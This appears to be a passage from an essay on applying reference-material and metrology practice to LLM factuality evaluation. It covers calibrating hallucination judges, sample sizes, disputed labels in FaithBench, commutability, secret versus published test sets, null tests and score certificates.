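| Assigned value | A label and the experts' confidence in it | An answer and its accepted variants | An average rate over several runs, with an interval |
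| Traceability | Experts' notes, the labelling rule and the evidence | An archived primary source | Stored responses, their labels and the evidence |
| Commutability | Judges treat the responses like those of current models | The questions expose the same differences between set-ups as ordinary ones | Faults in a test affect the model as they affect current models |
| Stated use | Checking judges | Checking answer keys and sharing questions | Checking a whole test |
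| Reason to expire | New judges may have seen it, or new models write differently | An answer may have changed | It no longer resembles current models, or current software can't run it |

Evaluators can use stored responses to measure how often a judge misses false responses and flags correct ones, and how changing its instructions affects both rates. Because the responses already exist, evaluators can't use them to detect a badly worded prompt, a token limit that cuts answers short or variation in the tested model's answers between runs.

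A certified question set can reveal mistakes in an evaluator's answer key, as SimpleQA Verified did for some of SimpleQA's answers. If two evaluators use the same set and still get different results, the questions aren't the reason. But the set doesn't reveal judging errors, since a judge can misread a correct reference answer. It also has no hallucination rate of its own, because that rate describes a model's answers.

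An evaluator can use a frozen model with a certified error rate to check its whole process, from the prompt to the final percentage. Suppose the certified rate is 30% ± 1.5 points and the evaluator measures 34% ± 1.5 points. The margin of error for the difference is √(1.5² + 1.5²), or 2.1 points, so the 4-point gap suggests a bias. If Llama's error rate on GSM8K had been certified, this check would have exposed Singapore's parsing error in the 2024 pilot before anyone compared results.

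Evaluators can't use the frozen model to locate the fault, though, or to detect a judge's mistakes if its missed errors and false alarms cancel out. They also can't use an open-weight model to detect changes in a hosted one, or problems that arise only with web search.

The certificate for a frozen model would need to record more than its weights. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) treat a judge as a combination of model file, chat template, instructions, decoding settings, parser and serving software, so changing any of these creates a new judge. The certificate could list the same items, along with a digital fingerprint of the weights. For a model served over the internet, Usami and colleagues could verify only the name the service reported.

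### How many responses a judge check needs

Suppose a judge's specificity is about 95%, so it passes 95% of truly correct responses, and an evaluator wants to estimate this figure to within 1 point with 95% confidence. The number of truly correct responses needed is:

n = 1.96² × S × (1 − S) / d²

Here S is the specificity and d is the margin of error, both as fractions:

n = 3.8416 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.01² = 1,824.8

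The evaluator therefore needs about 1,825 correct responses. A margin of 2 points would take 457, and a margin of 3 points only 203.

If a tenth of a model's responses are false and the judge catches 90% of them, a 1-point error in specificity shifts the corrected hallucination rate by about 1.1 points. For a model with a true hallucination rate of 1% or 2%, a 3-point margin of error in specificity would make the correction almost useless.

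Estimating sensitivity requires a separate sample of false responses. Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within 3 points takes 385 of them. If only a tenth of responses are false, experts would have to label about 3,850 randomly chosen responses to find that many. Producers can save work by adding false responses, because the two figures are calculated separately, but the additions must be typical of the errors models make. Errors invented for the test may be easier to spot.

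The formula assumes that the judge's errors are independent. If the set contains ten correct responses to each question and the judge's errors on those ten have a correlation of 0.1, the evaluator needs 1.9 times as many responses, or almost 3,500. Using many questions with one or two responses each is more efficient.

A larger set can't fix the error that mislabelled responses cause. Suppose 1% of the responses labelled "correct" are actually false, and the judge rightly flags 90% of those. Its measured specificity would be 94.15% instead of 95%, an error nearly as large as the 1-point margin. A producer can test for this by having new experts recheck a random sample. If they find no mistakes in 299 labels, the error rate is very probably below 1%.

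If three experts each spent five minutes on each of the 1,825 responses, the labelling would take about 456 hours in total, not counting time to discuss disagreements. That is a lot of work for one evaluator but a modest amount for a resource that many evaluators would share.

### Labels that experts dispute

The labels in *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) show how often experts disagree. The set contains ten models' summaries of 75 articles, 750 in all. Most of the 11 annotators were specialists in hallucination detection, and at least two of them marked each summary. When they worked independently, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0). After they discussed their differences, agreement on the clear-cut categories rose to 0.749. Annotators who confer are no longer independent, so producers of reference materials should also keep the labels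 from before the discussion.

Bao and colleagues found that "hallucinated" and "consistent" didn't cover every case, so they added two categories. A *questionable* passage is one that people may reasonably classify differently. A *benign* passage clearly goes beyond the article, but general knowledge or reasoning supports it and readers would accept it. All other hallucinations are *unwanted*. The published rates depend heavily on which of these categories are counted as hallucinations.

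| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted and questionable | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 53.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.0% | 53.3% | 61.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0% | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.3% | 66.7% | 77.3% |

Claude ties for third among the ten models when only unwanted hallucinations count, but drops to seventh, behind the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, when all hallucinations count. Each model has only 75 summaries, so small gaps between models mean little, but Claude's drop comes from 16 summaries whose worst fault was a benign addition.

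Following NIST's approach to identities, a producer could certify the clear labels and publish the disputed ones as uncertified information. Evaluators would calculate sensitivity and specificity from the certified labels, then report separately what share of the disputed responses the judge flagged. Deleting the disputed responses would overstate judges' accuracy, as leaving out the borderline summaries overstated FaithJudge's sensitivity.

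A certificate also has to specify how to combine annotators' judgments into one label. Bao and colleagues used the most severe label any annotator gave, and their percentages imply 424 unwanted and 175 consistent summaries. Tamber and colleagues, who developed FaithJudge, used 396 unwanted and 203 consistent summaries. At least 28 of the same 750 summaries must therefore have had different labels in the two studies, perhaps because the teams combined the judgments differently or someone corrected the labels in between.

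The set had already changed once. The preprint of *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) included only 660 summaries. With the same prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's balanced accuracy as a detector was 57.7% on that version and 56.0% on the final one. The difference is small, but anyone who quotes "the FaithBench score" needs to give the version.

Some labels are beyond dispute. For one experiment, Usami and colleagues wrote 96 small programming tasks, each with two correct programs and a faulty one. They ran the programs on every permitted input, 51,960 in all, so they needed no expert opinion to establish which were correct. Producers could establish labels in a similar way for questions about arithmetic or the contents of a fixed database, but not for most questions about law or medicine.

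### Hard cases and old models

RAGAS, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check a summary piece by piece, was the best detector that Bao and colleagues tested on FaithBench, but its balanced accuracy was only 62.3%. GPT-4o reached 56.2% with a simple prompt and 52.2% with one that asked it to reason step by step.

Much of this poor performance follows from how the team chose the summaries. It ran five detectors, including GPT-4o and Vectara's HHEM, on Vectara's leaderboard data and kept articles for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. When five detectors split three to two, two or three must be wrong, so their average accuracy on such summaries must be between 40% and 60%.

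The scoring also put strict detectors at a disadvantage. Bao and colleagues counted benign additions as acceptable when they graded the detectors, so a detector that flagged a true statement missing from the article was marked wrong, even though the article didn't support the statement.

FaithBench is useful for finding a judge's weaknesses, but its figures don't apply to ordinary summaries, as Bao and colleagues warn. Suppose a judge passes 99% of easy correct summaries and 60% of hard ones. If 5% of ordinary summaries are hard, its overall specificity is about 97%. An evaluator who corrected a leaderboard using the 60% figure from a set of hard cases would get absurd results. A calibration set should therefore contain easy and hard responses in known proportions, so that users can reweight them to match their own tests.

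A set can also stop being representative as models change. The following invented figures show how an evaluator could notice this without new expert labels.

| Judge (invented) | Share flagged in the reference set | Share flagged among current models' responses |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 12% |
| B | 20% | 18% |

Suppose judges A and B give similar results on the reference set, but judge B flags 50% more errors than judge A on current responses. The set isn't commutable for these two judges, meaning that the relationship between their results on it doesn't hold for current responses. A correction based on the set would be wrong for at least one of them. Agreement on both sets would be encouraging but not conclusive, since both judges could miss the same new kind of error.

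No published test seems to compare factuality judges in this way on labelled responses from old and new models, but there are good reasons to expect problems. FaithBench's summaries come from 2024 models, mostly the smallest of their families, and most of its articles are under 400 words, far shorter than the longest in Vectara's current test. The kinds of error also differ between models. Benign additions were the worst fault in 21% of Claude's summaries but only 7% of Mistral 7B's, so a set made up mostly of Mistral's summaries would hardly test how a judge treats true additions.

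ISO's 2024 standard on assessing materials mentions the need to check commutability but gives no technical details. A reasonable routine would be to add responses from new models every year and have experts label enough of them for a comparison. With 457 correct responses from current models, an evaluator could estimate specificity on them to within 2 percentage points and check whether it differed much from the certified set's figure. NIST likewise reissues its serum, adding a new letter to the name each time.

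### Published or secret

A language model used as a judge can learn the published labels of a reference set, a problem that doesn't arise with reference serum. If a judge's developer trains it on those responses and labels, the judge will score well on that set without improving on anything else. Usami and colleagues drew their main test from RewardBench 2, a public collection, and acknowledge that the judges' training data may have included it.

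Keeping the material secret prevents this but also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in it. Other researchers found FaithBench's label problems because they could read the summaries. Even with secrecy, a team can learn what scores well on a hidden test by submitting to it repeatedly. Norman and colleagues recall a 2015 image-recognition contest in which one team submitted 200 versions of its system, more than all other entrants combined.

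In July, NIST (2026) announced its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on secret data. Data providers submit datasets that nobody else can access, model developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment with common metrics. The initial tasks are image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so AITE doesn't yet measure factuality. NIST plans to add tasks, which could include judging. A data provider could submit labelled responses, and NIST would test how well a judge reproduces the labels.

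Producers can also combine the two approaches. A producer could prepare several equivalent batches of responses, publish one as an example and keep the rest secret. It would publish a digital fingerprint of each secret file, then release the file when the batch expires, so that anyone could confirm that it hadn't changed and check the labels. This would take considerable labelling work, since five batches with 1,825 correct responses each would require more than 9,000 labelled responses. But calibrating a hosted judge would then show its developer only the responses, not the labels, and each batch would be in use for a limited time.

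### A reference system that moves

AILuminate, a safety test from the industry association MLCommons, already grades models against a reference. It measures how often chatbots respond unsafely to prompts about 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm, not their general factual accuracy. MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models that have fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, and uses the worse of their scores as the reference (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*). A model is "Good" if its rate of unsafe responses is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate, and "Fair" if it is between 1.5 and 3 times.

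This reference would make a poor check sample because it changes whenever better small models appear. If a model's unsafe rate stays at 3% while the reference falls from 3% to 1.5%, the model's grade drops from "Good" to "Fair". MLCommons intends this, because it wants expectations to rise over time. But nobody could use the grades to tell whether the test itself had drifted unless MLCommons kept running the old reference models alongside the new ones.

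Ghosh and colleagues also argue that dividing by the reference score largely cancels out the judge's bias, because the judge makes the same errors on both. This is true when the judge misses unsafe responses, but not when it flags safe ones, and they report that false alarms are more common. Suppose the judge catches 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 3% of safe ones. A model with a true unsafe rate of 2% would score 4.7%, and a reference with a true rate of 1% would score 3.9%. The measured ratio would be 1.2, so the model would be graded "Good" even though its true ratio of 2 is only "Fair". An evaluator who divided one hallucination rate by another would have the same problem, and it would be worst for the most accurate models.

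To stop developers from tailoring their systems to the test, MLCommons keeps some prompts hidden and doesn't disclose how it combines its judge models' verdicts. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how much of a grade comes from false alarms.

### Null tests and certificates

A simple way to check an instrument is to see whether it gives a reading when there is nothing to measure. Usami and colleagues gave judges two identical answers and asked which was better. The correct verdict is always a tie, and they call any other verdict *dark current*, after the signal a light sensor produces in the dark.

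In the main study, two judges each compared 102 such pairs under both neutral and strict instructions, and never chose a winner. With no errors in 102 trials, the true error rate could still be as high as 2.9%. The judges also compared good answers with worse ones. Under the strict instructions, one judge picked the benchmark's preferred answer only 59% of the time, mostly because it declared far more ties. A judge that called every pair a tie would pass the null test but couldn't tell good answers from worse ones.

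A judge can also pass overall while doing poorly in one area. On a further 485 tasks, another judge, given the strict instructions, picked the preferred answer 80% of the time overall but only 38% of the time on tasks about following precise instructions. A certificate for a factuality judge should therefore list the judge's results by subject.

These tests compare pairs of answers, but a similar test could be made for hallucination judges. An evaluator could submit summaries made entirely of sentences copied from the article, or short answers identical to the reference answer, and count how many the judge flags. The copied sentences would need to be chosen carefully, because they can mislead out of context. If the judge flagged none of 299, its false-alarm rate on such easy cases would very probably be below 1%. The test is cheap and needs no experts, but it doesn't show how the judge handles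 paraphrases or measure its sensitivity.

Results should also come with a certificate. Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026), in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, propose a signed, dated, machine-readable file that identifies the model, software version and test data, and gives the score, its interval and the method behind it. Their example has a score of 0.808, an interval from 0.768 to 0.847, and a 90-day deadline for repeating the measurement. The score would clearly pass if the required minimum were 0.75, but a minimum of 0.80 falls inside the interval, so a person would have to decide.

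Sokolov and colleagues tried their method on credit data and a simulated AI agent, not on hallucination rates. They found that when several measures come from the same test sample, their errors are related, and ignoring this made the interval in their example 11% too narrow. Accuracy and hallucination rates also usually come from the same responses, so a certificate for a score that combines them would have to allow for these related errors.

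The expiry date is probably the most useful part of the proposal, because AA-Omniscience has had three judges in about a year. The signature proves only that nobody has altered the certificate since it was issued, so a signed certificate can still contain a badly biased rate.

### Fixing the wrong measurand

Norman and colleagues argue for open benchmarks that experts help build from the start. They want evaluators to publish the questions, code and scores, so that developers can test their models privately as often as they like and other researchers can find mistakes. They developed 64 questions about voting procedures and medical diagnoses. A political practitioner helped write the voting questions, but the researchers wrote the medical ones themselves and asked a physician for plausible diagnoses afterwards. They concluded that measurements lack validity if experts join late.

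One of the medical questions describes joint pain, morning stiffness and swollen fingers and asks whether the user has psoriatic arthritis. A doctor would want to examine the patient and order tests before answering. A reference answer of "yes" or "no" would therefore reward models for being more confident than a doctor should be, even if an expert labeled the responses carefully. The case study is too small to show how common such questions are, but it supports involving experts before the questions are final.

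The main objection to any standard is that it may fix the wrong measurand and make that choice hard to change. In food chemistry, for example, laboratories often estimate protein by measuring nitrogen, which is easier. In 2008, investigators found that suppliers in China had added melamine, a nitrogen-rich industrial chemical, to diluted milk so that it would pass protein tests. A perfect reference material for nitrogen would not have helped, because the laboratories were already measuring nitrogen correctly.

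A reference set for hallucinations could go wrong in a similar way. If it counted every true addition to a summary as a hallucination, developers might train models to leave out helpful context. If it counted uncited statements as hallucinations, as Norman and colleagues' definition does, models might learn to cite a source for everything, whether or not the source was any good. Evaluators who calibrated their judges against the set would then report closely matching hallucination rates, and this agreement would make the mistake harder to notice.

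Producers can reduce this risk by labelling several properties of each response instead of giving one overall verdict. For example, a claim that a summary adds to its source article could be labelled "true", "not in the article" and "no source cited". An evaluator of factuality would count the claim as correct, an evaluator of faithfulness would count it as unsupported, and both could use the same set. If the field later changed its definition, experts wouldn't have to relabel every response from scratch. Labelling more properties takes longer, and it doesn't help if the questions are unlike those people ask.

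Aiming for agreement before accuracy would also make sense. Beauchamp and colleagues distinguish *standardisation*, which adjusts measurements so that they give true values, from *harmonisation*, which makes them agree with one another when nobody knows the true value. NIST offers non-certified materials for harmonisation and exploratory ones for studying new measurement problems. A set of stored responses could start as exploratory material in an interlaboratory study of judges. Its producer would certify only the labels that independent experts agreed on and that still suited current models' responses.
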